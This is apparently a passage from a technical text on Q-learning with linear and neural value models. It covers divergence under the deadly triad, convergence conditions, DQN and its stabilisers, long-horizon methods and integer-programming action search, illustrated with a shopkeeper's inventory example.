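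For a fixed policy, the equation is the same but without the maximum, which makes it a set of linear equations. With the maximum, each possible greedy policy gives its own set of linear equations, and a solution to one of these sets is valid only if its greedy policy is the one that produced the set. There may be no valid solution, or several.

Suppose the shopkeeper gathers data by ordering at random. If she assumes that the greedy policy is the optimal one, the four equations have a solution in which ordering at stock 1 looks better than waiting by 0.56. That contradicts the assumption. If she assumes that the greedy policy always fills the shelf, the solution agrees with it:

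| Stock | Order | True action value | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.27 | 8.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.58 |
| 0 | 2 | 10.33 | 10.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 11.5 | 11.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.33 | 12.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 13.33 | 13.84 |

With small steps, weights that start near this solution settle there. The resulting policy loses up to 0.5, as the policy from the least-squares line did. A table trained on the same random days would find the optimal order.

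### Why the proof for tables breaks

The proof for tables relied on the Bellman update shrinking the largest error by a factor of γ. A linear model adds a least-squares fit after each update, which shrinks the mean squared error over the data instead. Mou (2026), in *Continuous-time reinforcement learning*, traces the instability to this mismatch.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) contains an example small enough to follow by hand. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There is one decision in each state and no reward, so both states are worth 0. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimates are θ and 2θ. The discount factor is 0.99, and 99% of the data come from state 1. Starting from θ = 1, one Bellman update and one fit give:

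| | Estimate for state 1 | Estimate for state 2 | Largest error | Mean squared error over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.03 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| After the fit | 1.94 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.88 |

Each step slightly reduces its own kind of error but greatly increases the other kind. Together, the two steps nearly double the weight, and the next round nearly doubles it again.

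Q-learning takes smaller steps but moves in the same direction. An update in state 1 has a temporal difference of 0.99 × 2θ − θ = 0.98θ, which pushes the weight away from zero. Updates in state 2 have a temporal difference of −0.02θ and push the weight back towards zero, but they are rare. On average, each update multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.97α, so with α = 0.1 it doubles about every seven or eight updates. The weight keeps growing because raising the estimate for state 1 towards its target raises the target by almost twice as much.

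If the policy being evaluated is fixed, collecting data by following it prevents divergence, because states then appear in the data as often as the policy visits them. Q-learning learns about the greedy policy, which changes with the weights, so nobody can collect such data beforehand.

### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the dangerous combination the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. The two-state example has all three, and removing any one of them cures it:

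- With a separate weight for each state, the model is a table and the estimates converge to 0.
- With whole-path returns as targets, every target is 0 and the weight shrinks with each update.
- With data from a run that follows the process, nearly every update happens in state 2, and the weight shrinks slowly. The share of state 2 in the data must exceed 96%.

Leemon Baird published a similar example in 1995. As Rawat describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy being learned, while the data cover all six states evenly. The weights of a linear model then grow without limit.

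Rawat's rule that any two parts of the triad are safe together is a good one for linear models that evaluate a fixed policy, but it doesn't hold in general. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's spiral-shaped model diverged even though its data came from the policy it was evaluating. Combining all three parts doesn't always cause trouble either, since the shopkeeper's linear model did so and still had a stable solution.

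### Full refits and small steps

Projected value iteration is fitted value iteration with exact averages. It tries to solve the same equation as Q-learning, but Lee and Lim give two examples in which one method succeeds and the other fails. Both examples have one decision per state, no rewards and γ = 0.9, so the correct weight is 0.

| | Two states, features 1 and −10 | One state, feature 10 |
|---|---|---|
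| Step size for Q-learning | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight after one full refit | −4.03θ | 0.9θ |
| Weight after one average Q-learning step | 0 | −4θ |

In the two-state example, both states lead to state 2, and 99% of the data come from state 1. With a weight of 1, the estimate for state 2 is −10, so the target for state 1 is −9. A full refit moves the weight to −4.03, and the next one moves it to 16.2. The correct weight lies between 1 and −4.03, so a smaller step in the same direction can reach it. With α = 0.1, the average step reaches it exactly.

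In the one-state example, refitting moves the weight steadily towards 0, but Q-learning overshoots. The squared feature is 100, so a step size of 0.5 moves the prediction by 50 times the error.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. In both examples, the average Q-learning step multiplies the weight by 1 − 10α, so it converges for any step size below 0.2. Projected value iteration has no step size to reduce. With one feature and one decision per state, small enough Q-learning steps converge whenever full refits do. This is not guaranteed with several features.

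### Conditions that guarantee convergence

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gives a sufficient condition for Q-learning with a fixed training policy to converge. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the training data, where φ is the feature vector, and let Σ*(θ) be the same average with each decision replaced by the greedy one for the weights θ. Q-learning converges if, for every θ, Σ exceeds 2γ²Σ*(θ) by some margin. To meet this condition, the training data must already contain many of the decisions the greedy policy would make.

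Melo and colleagues corrected this condition and its proof after the paper first appeared, and they write that practical problems will seldom meet it. If every decision has features of the same overall size, the condition requires γ to be below 0.71, which excludes even the shop. The same limit applies when each state has only one decision, although following the policy is then enough for convergence at any γ below 1. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence about whether Q-learning will work.

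*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) uses a different condition. For every greedy policy, the average update to each weight must correct that weight's own error more strongly than the errors in all the other weights combined can disturb it. The projected Bellman equation then has exactly one solution, and Q-learning converges to it. A table always satisfies the condition if the data include every state-action pair, but the condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. Lim and Lee also give an example in which Q-learning converges, as the condition guarantees, but to a solution whose policy is suboptimal.

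Lee and Lim's later paper treats Q-learning as a system that switches between linear updates, one for each greedy policy. If the errors shrink in the long run under every possible sequence of switches, Q-learning converges to a unique solution. This condition can prove convergence where cruder bounds can't. But it also covers sequences that Q-learning would never produce, so it may not be met even when Q-learning converges. The one-product shop has six policies to check, but the twenty-product shop has too many to list.

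### No solution, or two

Suppose the shopkeeper also chooses between two window displays, A and B, every day. Each display earns 1 a day and affects nothing else, and γ is 0.9 here, so each has a true value of 10. Her only feature is the size of the display, 1 for A and 2 for B, so her linear model estimates their values as θ and 2θ. She picks a display at random each day.

If θ is positive, B looks better and the target for both displays is 1 + 1.8θ. The average change in the weight is α(1.5 + 0.2θ), which is positive. If θ is negative, A looks better and the average change is α(1.5 − 1.15θ), which is also positive. No weight makes the change zero, so the projected equation has no solution and the weight grows forever.

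If each display costs 1 a day instead, each has a true value of −10, and there are two solutions for θ. At θ = −1.30, the estimates are −1.3 and −2.6. At θ = 7.5, they are 7.5 and 15, although neither display ever earns anything. Weights below 7.5 move to −1.30, and weights above it grow without limit.

Mehta and Meyn (2026) prove in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that these outcomes are typical. With a single nonnegative feature and a training policy that does not depend on the estimates, the equation has one, two or no solutions, depending on the problem.

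### Letting the training policy follow the estimates

In the window example, the weight can settle if the shopkeeper usually shows the display with the higher estimated value. If she always showed B, the weight would settle at 5, which gives B its true value of 10. The weight grows without limit only if she shows A on more than a third of the days.

Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, turned this idea into a general result. His training policy is a smoothed version of the greedy policy with some random exploration. In the version that Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, use, the probability of decision a in state s is

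ε / (number of decisions) + (1 − ε) exp(κ Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(κ Q(s, b))

Here ε is the share of random exploration, and κ sets how strongly the policy favours decisions with high estimates. When the weight vector is longer than 1, κ is a constant κ₀ divided by the vector's length. Doubling large weights therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and small changes in the weights never cause abrupt changes in the data.

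Meyn proved that if ε is small enough and κ₀ large enough, the weights stay within a fixed bound and the projected equation has at least one solution. The theorem applies to the unmodified Q-learning update, and it requires finitely many states and decisions, features that don't duplicate each other, and random decisions that reach every relevant state. According to Meyn, the stability of linear Q-learning had been open for over thirty years.

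With ε = 0.1 and κ₀ = 3, the shopkeeper shows A on about 9% of days, and the weight settles at 6.6 instead of growing without limit. The estimates are then 6.6 and 13.2, although both displays are worth 10.

Liu and colleagues showed that if the step sizes shrink like 1/t, the effect of the starting weights on the expected squared length of the weights fades like a power of 1/t, and that it fades faster if the steps shrink more slowly. A constant remains that more data cannot reduce. It depends on the number of states, so it is unlikely to be informative for a large problem. They also prove that a table trained with a similar policy converges to the true action values. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives further convergence results for the same unmodified algorithm and argues that any new training policy should follow the same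 design.

Bounded weights can still settle on the wrong answer. Mehta and Meyn built a cost-minimisation problem with two states, two decisions and γ = 0.75. One of their two features is the true Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The other is the Q-function of the same problem with different costs, yet the weights (0, 1) are also a solution.

The second solution survives because its estimates are correct for every state-decision pair that its greedy policy visits. That policy takes decision 0 in state 0 and decision 1 in state 1, and the true and altered costs are the same for these two pairs. Decision 1 in state 0 costs 4.49 in the altered problem and 1.03 in the true one, but the policy never takes that decision, so the true cost is never observed. Starting in state 0, the policy has a discounted cost of 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy. The same thing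 happened to the shopkeeper, who filled the shelf every morning and so never saw a shelf with one unit.

A little exploration moves the bad solution only slightly, to (0.0076, 0.9942) with ε = 0.001 and κ₀ = 20. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point between the two solutions, and about half the runs went to each. They recommend running the algorithm several times, simulating each resulting policy and keeping the best one.

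Training with purely random decisions has only the correct solution in this problem but no solution in the window example, so neither way of choosing decisions is best everywhere. Mehta and Meyn prove that, with one weight, training with Meyn's policy converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights it may cycle forever, and with more weights it can behave in more complicated ways.

SARSA, which uses the decision actually taken next in its target, has a similar limit. Melo and colleagues prove that it converges with linear features if the training policy changes gradually enough with the weights and keeps exploring. As exploration shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the greedy one, which changes abruptly when a different decision gets the highest estimated value, so the proof no longer applies.

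### Changing the algorithm or the features

Other remedies change the update or restrict the features. The window displays show what some of them do to the estimates:

| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 10 |
| Random training, plain Q-learning | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| Training policy that follows the estimates | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Random training with regularization of 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
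| Random training, target copy, values capped at 10 | 6 | 12, capped to 10 |
| One value shared by both displays | 10 | 10 |

Regularization subtracts a multiple η of each weight at every update, which pulls the weights towards zero. Lim and Lee prove that a large enough η guarantees a unique solution and convergence, whatever the features. With k features, each below 1/√k in size, any η above 3 is enough. However, regularization adds a bias that more data cannot remove. If the shopkeeper rescales the displays to 0.45 and 0.9 to meet this condition and sets η just above 3, the estimate for B is about 0.2 instead of 10. A smaller η adds less bias but has no such general guarantee.

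Another remedy is to compute targets from a second copy of the weights that is refreshed only occasionally. This makes Q-learning behave more like repeated refitting, so on its own it can help or hurt. In Lee and Lim's two-state example, plain Q-learning reaches the correct weight at once. Refreshing the copy every second update still leads to convergence, but refreshing it every third update or less often makes the weight diverge. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) extends the switching analysis to derive a test for any given refresh period.

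Truncation adds the missing safeguard by capping the estimated values at a level that no true value can exceed. In the window example, no display can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), Q-learning with both a target copy and truncation is provably stable, and the number of samples it needs grows like 1/ε² for a permitted error ε. This ε is in addition to an error that comes from the features, which more data cannot remove.

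Matrix-gain methods, which Meyn calls Zap Q-learning, multiply each update by the inverse of an estimated matrix that describes how the average update responds to each weight. On average, the weights then move straight toward a solution, as in Newton's method. With the 231 features of the twenty-product shop, inverting the matrix takes about 12 million multiplications per step, though Meyn has proposed a version that avoids the inversion. But the solution the method reaches may be bad. When each display costs 1 a day and the weight starts at 1, plain Q-learning moves the weight to −1.30, while the matrix gain moves it to 7.5, where both displays appear to earn money.

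Baird's remedy was to minimise the mean squared gap between the estimates and their Bellman updates. This is ordinary minimisation, so it avoids the runaway growth, but it settles on different weights. It also needs the average features of the next state, which can't be determined from a single transition. Mehta and Meyn report that this objective has two local minima in their two-state problem. Minimising it can also be very slow, since errors in some directions shrink at a rate proportional to (1 − γ)², which is 0.0001 at γ = 0.99.

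The original proof still holds for some choices of features. If every estimate is a weighted average of stored values, and every stored value is a weighted average of Bellman updates, neither averaging step can increase the largest error, so the combined update still multiplies it by at most γ. Grouping states and interpolating between stored points both meet these conditions. The two-state example does not, because its estimate for state 2 is always twice its estimate for state 1.

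In *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, Wang (2026) extends this approach to continuous states and a single long run of data. The method has a unique solution, and its sampling error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, Kara (2026) proves that Q-learning with grouped states and decisions converges even when the state omits relevant information, provided the data have stable long-run averages. But averaging within groups cannot extrapolate, so the owner of the twenty-product shop would need stored values throughout the range of possible shelves. Any differences that the averaging smooths over would remain as error.

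Finally, random events can make the problem easier. Mou studies systems in continuous time, such as some in finance and engineering, in which random noise pushes the state in every direction. The noise smooths the value function, and fitting both the values and their slopes then limits the errors. The algorithm alternates two regressions and needs about as much data as ordinary regression. This result does not apply to the shop, because its stock moves in whole units and the shopkeeper never receives more than she ordered.

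### Stable is not the same as learnable

Even if the owner finds features for which the optimal action values are a weighted sum, there may be no method that can find a good policy in a reasonable time. Mou cites results showing that, without further assumptions, no model-free method can match the guarantees of ordinary regression. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that when only the optimal values are linear, the computing time needed in the worst case can grow exponentially.

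Karimi and Tan asked whether it helps if the action values of many other policies are linear too. They assume this for every policy in a set of greedy policies, one for each choice of weights on a second list of features. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the set is still NP-hard, even with two decisions per state and a simulator that can produce a transition for any state and decision. So no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such problem unless P = NP. The proof encodes logic puzzles as decision problems, so a fast learner would also solve the puzzles quickly. For a set of smoothed greedy policies, they show that the time required grows exponentially in roughly the cube root of the number of features, under a stronger assumption about how hard such puzzles are.

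If the action values of every policy are linear, an efficient method exists for learners with such a simulator. Learning from a real run is harder. Methods that need only a moderate number of samples have existed since 2023, but they depend on optimisation problems that take too long to solve. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an efficient method for environments where the same decision in the same state always leads to the same next state.

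A different assumption, linear Bellman completeness, is that whenever tomorrow's values are a weighted sum of the features, the Bellman update gives values for today that are also a weighted sum of the features. Value iteration with a quadratic cost and linear dynamics has this property, which is why one coefficient per round was enough there. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) call it a necessary condition for repeated least-squares fitting to succeed in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*.

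The shop fails this test when its features are a constant and the number of units on the shelf after ordering. Suppose the weight on the units is −1 and ignore the rewards. The best decision is then to order nothing, and shelves of 0, 1 and 2 units today lead to an average of 0, 0.25 and 1 unit on the next shelf. These averages do not lie on a straight line. With the constant as the only feature, the shop would pass, because the update of a constant is a constant. Adding a feature can therefore destroy completeness, even though it never makes an ordinary fit worse.

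Under completeness, a moderate number of samples is enough to learn a good policy, but the known general methods take too long to run. The difficulty comes from exploration. A standard approach adds a reward bonus in situations the learner has rarely seen, but the bonus is not a weighted sum of the features, so the updated values need not be one either.

Earlier methods were efficient for a small, fixed number of possible decisions, but the resources they needed grew exponentially with that number. Mhammedi and colleagues removed that limit for problems with deterministic transitions, though the rewards and the starting state may be random. Their method searches for a small set of policies whose average features can be combined to give those of every other policy, then uses data from these policies to estimate the values. For long decision vectors, it needs only a solver that can find the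 best decision for given weights. The result does not cover the shop, because its demand is random.

The strongest common assumption is that the transition probabilities are themselves weighted sums of the features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φₖ(s, a)μₖ(s′)

where the learner knows the features φ but not the functions μ. If the rewards are weighted sums as well, the Bellman update of any function is linear in the features, exploration bonuses cause no difficulty, and efficient algorithms exist. A table is the special case with one feature per pair. The one-product shop needs three features of this kind, one for each shelf level. With twenty products whose demands are independent, the number of features needed is 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, as many as there are post-decision states.

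## Q-learning with neural networks

Every value model so far has needed someone to choose its features. A neural network computes its own features from the raw inputs and adjusts them during training.

Most networks consist of layers of simple units. A common unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer computes only a weighted sum, so the network is a linear value model whose features are learned.

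In the one-product shop, a straight line gave the wrong order because it could not show that the second unit is worth less than the first. Adding one ReLU fixes this. If y is the number of units on the shelf, 8.27 + 3.23y − 1.4 max(0, y − 1) gives all three true values. The shopkeeper could have built this feature by hand if she had known where the bend was, but a network can find the bend from data.

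The update is the same as before, except that each weight now moves by αδ times the derivative of the estimate with respect to that weight. For a weight in the last layer, this derivative is the feature it multiplies. Updating the earlier layers changes the features, which changes the estimates for many other states. The convergence results for linear models assume fixed features, so they don't apply here.

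### The deep Q-network

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind combined Q-learning with a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Their first version, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), learned from stored experience. The 2015 version added a second, frozen copy of the network. The method became known as the deep Q-network, or DQN.

The state is the last four frames of the game, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network has one output per possible action, so one calculation gives all the action values and the program only has to pick the largest. Let θ be the current weights and θ⁻ the weights of the frozen copy. The procedure is:

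1. With a small probability, take a random action. Otherwise take the action with the largest output.
2. Store the state, action, reward and next state in a buffer that holds the last million transitions, with a flag d that is 1 if the game ended and 0 if it didn't.
3. Every few steps, draw a small batch of transitions at random from the buffer, for instance 32.
4. For each one, compute the target r + γ(1 − d) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) with the frozen copy.
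5. Change θ slightly to reduce the average squared gap between the targets and Q(s, a; θ), treating the targets as constants.
6. At regular intervals, for instance every 10,000 frames, copy θ into θ⁻.

The buffer, called experience replay, helps because successive frames are similar. A network trained on them in order would adjust to the current part of the game and make its estimates for the rest worse. Random draws from the buffer mix old and new situations, and the network can train on each transition several times. But the stored transitions come from many past policies, so they match the current policy less well than fresh data would. The buffer also takes a lot of memory.

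The frozen copy, called a target network, keeps the targets from changing every time the weights do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a compromise, because learning can become unstable if the targets change at every step and would stop if they never changed. Many later algorithms instead move the copy a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at every step.

As with linear models, a frozen copy does not remove the cause of divergence. In the earlier example with estimates θ and 2θ, the weight would still nearly double each time the network finished fitting the frozen targets. The copy also delays learning, because new rewards reach the targets only after a refresh. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) analyses this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and suggests refreshing the copy once the network fits its current targets well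 enough, rather than on a fixed schedule.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), both devices improved DQN's results dramatically. Rawat reports that DQN did better than human players on 29 of 49 games with one design and one set of training parameters. However, the maximum in the target still pushed value estimates up, and random actions remained a weak way to explore.

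### How often deep Q-learning diverges

DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, and yet it worked. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, measured how often variants of it went wrong. They ran 336 versions on each of 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. The versions came from combining:

- four ways of computing the target
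- 1, 3 or 10 real rewards in the target before the estimate
- four network sizes
- seven ways of drawing from the buffer, most of which favoured transitions with large errors

Game scores were converted to rewards between −1 and 1 for training, and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The researchers counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded 100.

No run's value estimates grew without limit, but many exceeded 100. This happened in 61% of runs with the plain Q-learning target, which uses the current network both to choose the best next action and to value it. The share fell to 33% with a second target, in which the frozen copy chooses the action and the current network values it. This corrects the upward bias of the maximum, but the target still moves with the current network. The most stable targets were the two that take their values from the frozen copy, DQN's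 own and that of double Q-learning, in which the current network chooses the action and the frozen copy values it.

| Change | Plain Q-learning target | Double Q-learning target |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 real rewards in the target | 94% → 21% | also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% | about 10% throughout |
| More weight on transitions with large errors | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |

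The researchers expected a larger network to behave more like a table, but the results contradicted this. Larger networks still played better.

In many runs, the estimates rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a small example. With estimates θ and 2θ, the weight θ diverges. If a second adjustable weight u is added, making the estimates θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u), the values first grow and then settle at the correct 0. Extra flexibility can therefore allow estimates to recover after they initially grow too large.

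Runs with impossible values usually played worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates were too high by similar amounts and still ranked the actions correctly. The best version used the plain target, with ten real rewards and uniform draws from the buffer. The runs were short, and the percentages depend on which versions the researchers included. Several of these were deliberately risky, so 61% is not the failure rate of a typical project.

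### Learning without a buffer or a frozen copy

Some researchers tried to keep the networks stable without these devices. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, approximated the network's update with a linear one and studied when that update shrinks the largest error. They used this analysis to build an algorithm that has no frozen copy of the network and that matched or nearly matched the best methods on simulated robots.

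Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, found a simpler stabiliser in layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the outputs of a layer so that their overall size stays fixed. Suppose the weights of the last layer are off by a vector v, and let φ and φ′ be the features of the current pair and the next one. On average, an update increases the error if

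γ(v·φ′)(v·φ) − (v·φ)²

is positive. In the example with estimates θ and 2θ, an update in state 1 makes this 0.99 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 0.98, which is why the weight grew. For a given φ′, the expression can be at most γ²(v·φ′)²/4. Normalization keeps the length of φ′ at or below 1, so the limit becomes γ²/4 times the squared length of v, whatever policy produced the data. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.245. Pulling the last layer's weights towards zero slightly more strongly than this cancels the growth.

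Gallici and colleagues prove that this works for a whole network if it is wide enough and the hidden weights get a slight pull as well. The theorem does not give a width usable in practice. Because the pull biases the values towards zero, they recommend using it sparingly. They needed it only for Baird's counterexample, and normalization alone was enough in all their other tests. Convergence doesn't mean that the values are right, as the linear examples showed.

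PQN runs many copies of the game at once, updates the network on the fresh batch, and then discards the batch. It uses neither a large replay buffer nor a frozen copy of the network. The batch is varied because the copies of the game are in different situations, and it comes from the current policy. The targets are weighted averages of returns over several lengths, as in TD(λ).

After 400 million frames, PQN reached human level in 40 of the 57 Atari games. It trained on all 57 in about the time that DQN needs for one. It also matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the time. The games where it fell short of human level were mostly ones that are hard to explore. In tests on ten games, λ = 0.65 did far better than one-step targets. Adding back a buffer of a million transitions gave the same final score but took six times as long.

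PQN is fast because its simulators run on the same graphics chip as the network. It can also learn from a single environment, but a real shop produces only one transition a day, and discarding each one after a single use would be wasteful. Replay and frozen target networks therefore remain common. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the target network as the standard way to keep learning stable. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN with a new design for its image-processing layers.

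### Predicting values by classification

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) makes a second change, replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, the loss used to train image classifiers. The method divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities.

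Each target also has to become a set of probabilities. In the shop, no value is above 20, so the bin centres could be 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. A target of 12 then becomes a probability of 0.6 on 10 and 0.4 on 15, which have a weighted average of 12. The version that worked best, HL-Gauss, spreads the probability in a bell shape over about six neighbouring bins. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities and the network's, which is smallest when the two are equal.

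Replacing squared error with cross-entropy improved scores by 30% on single Atari games with one type of large network, and by 67% on a large robot-manipulation task. When one network learned many Atari games, its scores roughly doubled. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains to better handling of noisy targets and of targets that shift during training. With squared error, a target that is wrong by 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as a target that is wrong by 1 does. *XQC* (2025) proves that the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's outputs is bounded.

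The bins' range must be set in advance, and the bell shape distorts values near the ends of that range. With the five bins above and the usual amount of smoothing, a target of 20 would become a set of probabilities that averages about 18, because the upper half of the bell falls outside the range. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the usual cross-entropy loss gives biased values and proposes a version that preserves the average. Binning has spread anyway, and *Start Classifying* (2026) applies it to the value networks used in training language models.

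### Long horizons

Normalization and classification make each fit more reliable, but a one-step target still passes errors from each state to the one before it. As in backward regression, these errors can add up to 1/(1 − γ) times the error of a single fit. This factor is large for long tasks, which need a γ close to 1.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the program one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the program reaches the end. They trained one DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered the whole row.

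The one-step version got worse much faster than the other as the lock grew. Its values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the end. Both versions had similar temporal differences, so monitoring only those would not have revealed the problem. Larger networks, smaller steps and slower updates of the frozen copy helped little or not at all.

They then tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded transitions, a thousand times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. A network with 591 million weights didn't solve it either. The researchers had removed other difficulties, such as learning from images and gaps in the data, so these probably didn't cause the failures.

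Using several real rewards before each estimate improved results on many tasks. The best method, SHARSA, also split the policy into two parts, one that chose an intermediate goal and one that chose the movements towards it. SHARSA was the only method with a meaningful success rate on all four tasks, but it mastered only some of the goals.

*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) explains that estimating only every h steps reduces the factor 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). At γ = 0.999 and h = 10, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 100.

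Longer targets have a drawback when the data come from another policy, because they include the effects of that policy's later actions. Suppose the previous owner of the shop once found the shelf empty the morning after a good order and left it empty. A two-day target for the good order is then 1.65 too low because it includes the effect of leaving the shelf empty. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies look identical, even with unlimited data and no randomness.

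*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step targets and uses long paths only as a check. The check is that acting optimally now can't be worse on average than following the recorded actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards. Penalties push up an estimate that is lower than the recorded rewards plus a later estimate, and push down a later estimate that is so high it would break the same rule.

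On the longest maze task in the same benchmark, where a simulated humanoid needs thousands of steps, the average success rates were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One-step targets | 0% |
| Four-step targets | 38.4% |
| 64-step targets | 6.1% |
| One-step targets with penalties over 64 steps | 75.7% |

All rewards in this task are −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive. With one-step targets, the average estimate became positive in 14 of 15 runs and grew beyond 900, even with a frozen copy of the network. With the penalties, the values stayed in the possible range, and training took about 5% longer.

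The rule holds only on average, but the penalties apply it to single paths. In the shop, a day with two customers would raise the estimate more than a day with none would lower it. Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions and found that their method did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level. None of their tests was as random as daily demand in a shop.

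Another approach shortens the chain of estimates. If a recorded path leads from one place to another, its length is the sum of the lengths of its two halves. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) learns estimates for one-step paths first, then two-step paths, then four-step paths, and so on, so a path of 1,000 steps needs about ten rounds of estimates instead of 1,000. Because recorded paths may be detours, the method also has a second objective for finding shortcuts that combine several paths. This objective uses ordinary multi-step targets, so some of the long chain remains. *Transitive RL* (2025) had already joined path segments, but in no particular order. On the five hardest tasks, Jeon and Lee's method raised the best average score from 55 to 64 out of 100. It assumes that the task is to reach a goal and that an action in a given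 situation has only one possible outcome, so it doesn't transfer to the shop.

### Choosing long decision vectors

DQN has one output for each action and finds the best action by comparing them all. For an empty shop with twenty products, it would need 3.5 billion outputs. The network can instead take the order as an input and return one value, but then the owner has to search for the order with the highest value. She can't do this by maximising separate terms one by one, because the network is no longer a sum of such terms.

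An integer programme can do the search, because a ReLU is made of two straight pieces. Let u be a unit's weighted input, which always lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and let z be its output. With a variable b that is either 0 or 1, four constraints describe the unit exactly:

- z ≥ u
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ u − L(1 − b)
- z ≤ Ub

The constraints force z to equal u if b is 1, and to be 0 if b is 0. Every unit adds one yes-or-no variable, so the search becomes slower as the network grows, but some units don't need the variable. In the shop's formula, the bend has a negative weight, so a solver that maximises the total makes z as small as the first two constraints allow, which is already the correct value. A unit with a positive weight would need b, because the solver would otherwise make z as large as possible.

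*Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, 2021) applies this to supply networks with delivery times, fixed shipping costs and lost sales. It simulates the current policy, fits a network to the total discounted rewards that followed each state, and uses the improved policy for the next round. Because these reward totals contain no value estimates, errors can't feed back through bootstrapping.

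For each decision, the integer programme averages over a sample of possible demands. It contains one copy of the network for each sampled demand, since each leads to a different next state. The researchers chose state values over action values partly to keep the network small. An action-value network would also take the action as input, and if every location can ship to every other, an action has one component for each pair of locations.

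The table shows the average reward per period for the method, for four others that train a network to output the orders directly, and for a rule that refills each location to a fixed level when its stock falls below a threshold.

| Supply network | Integer programme | Best of the four other learning methods | Refill rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stores, larger supply | 515 | 499 | 513 |
| 3 stores | 400 | 398 | 314 |
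| 10 stores | 1,006 | 918 | 661 |
| 20 stores | 1,379 | 1,216 | 863 |
| 2 warehouses, 3 stores | 398 | 378 | 301 |
| The same, with two sources per store | 405 | 388 | 166 |
| 2 warehouses, 3 stores, unlimited supply | 206 | 137 | 209 |

Harsha and colleagues report an average gain of 14.7% over the best learning method. That figure matches the comparison with PPO alone, and half of it comes from the last row, where PPO did badly and the refill rule did slightly better than the integer programme. The refill rule was handicapped in the other rows because the researchers set its levels as if supply were unlimited. The gains for 10 and 20 stores are more informative, though results for 20 stores varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 190).

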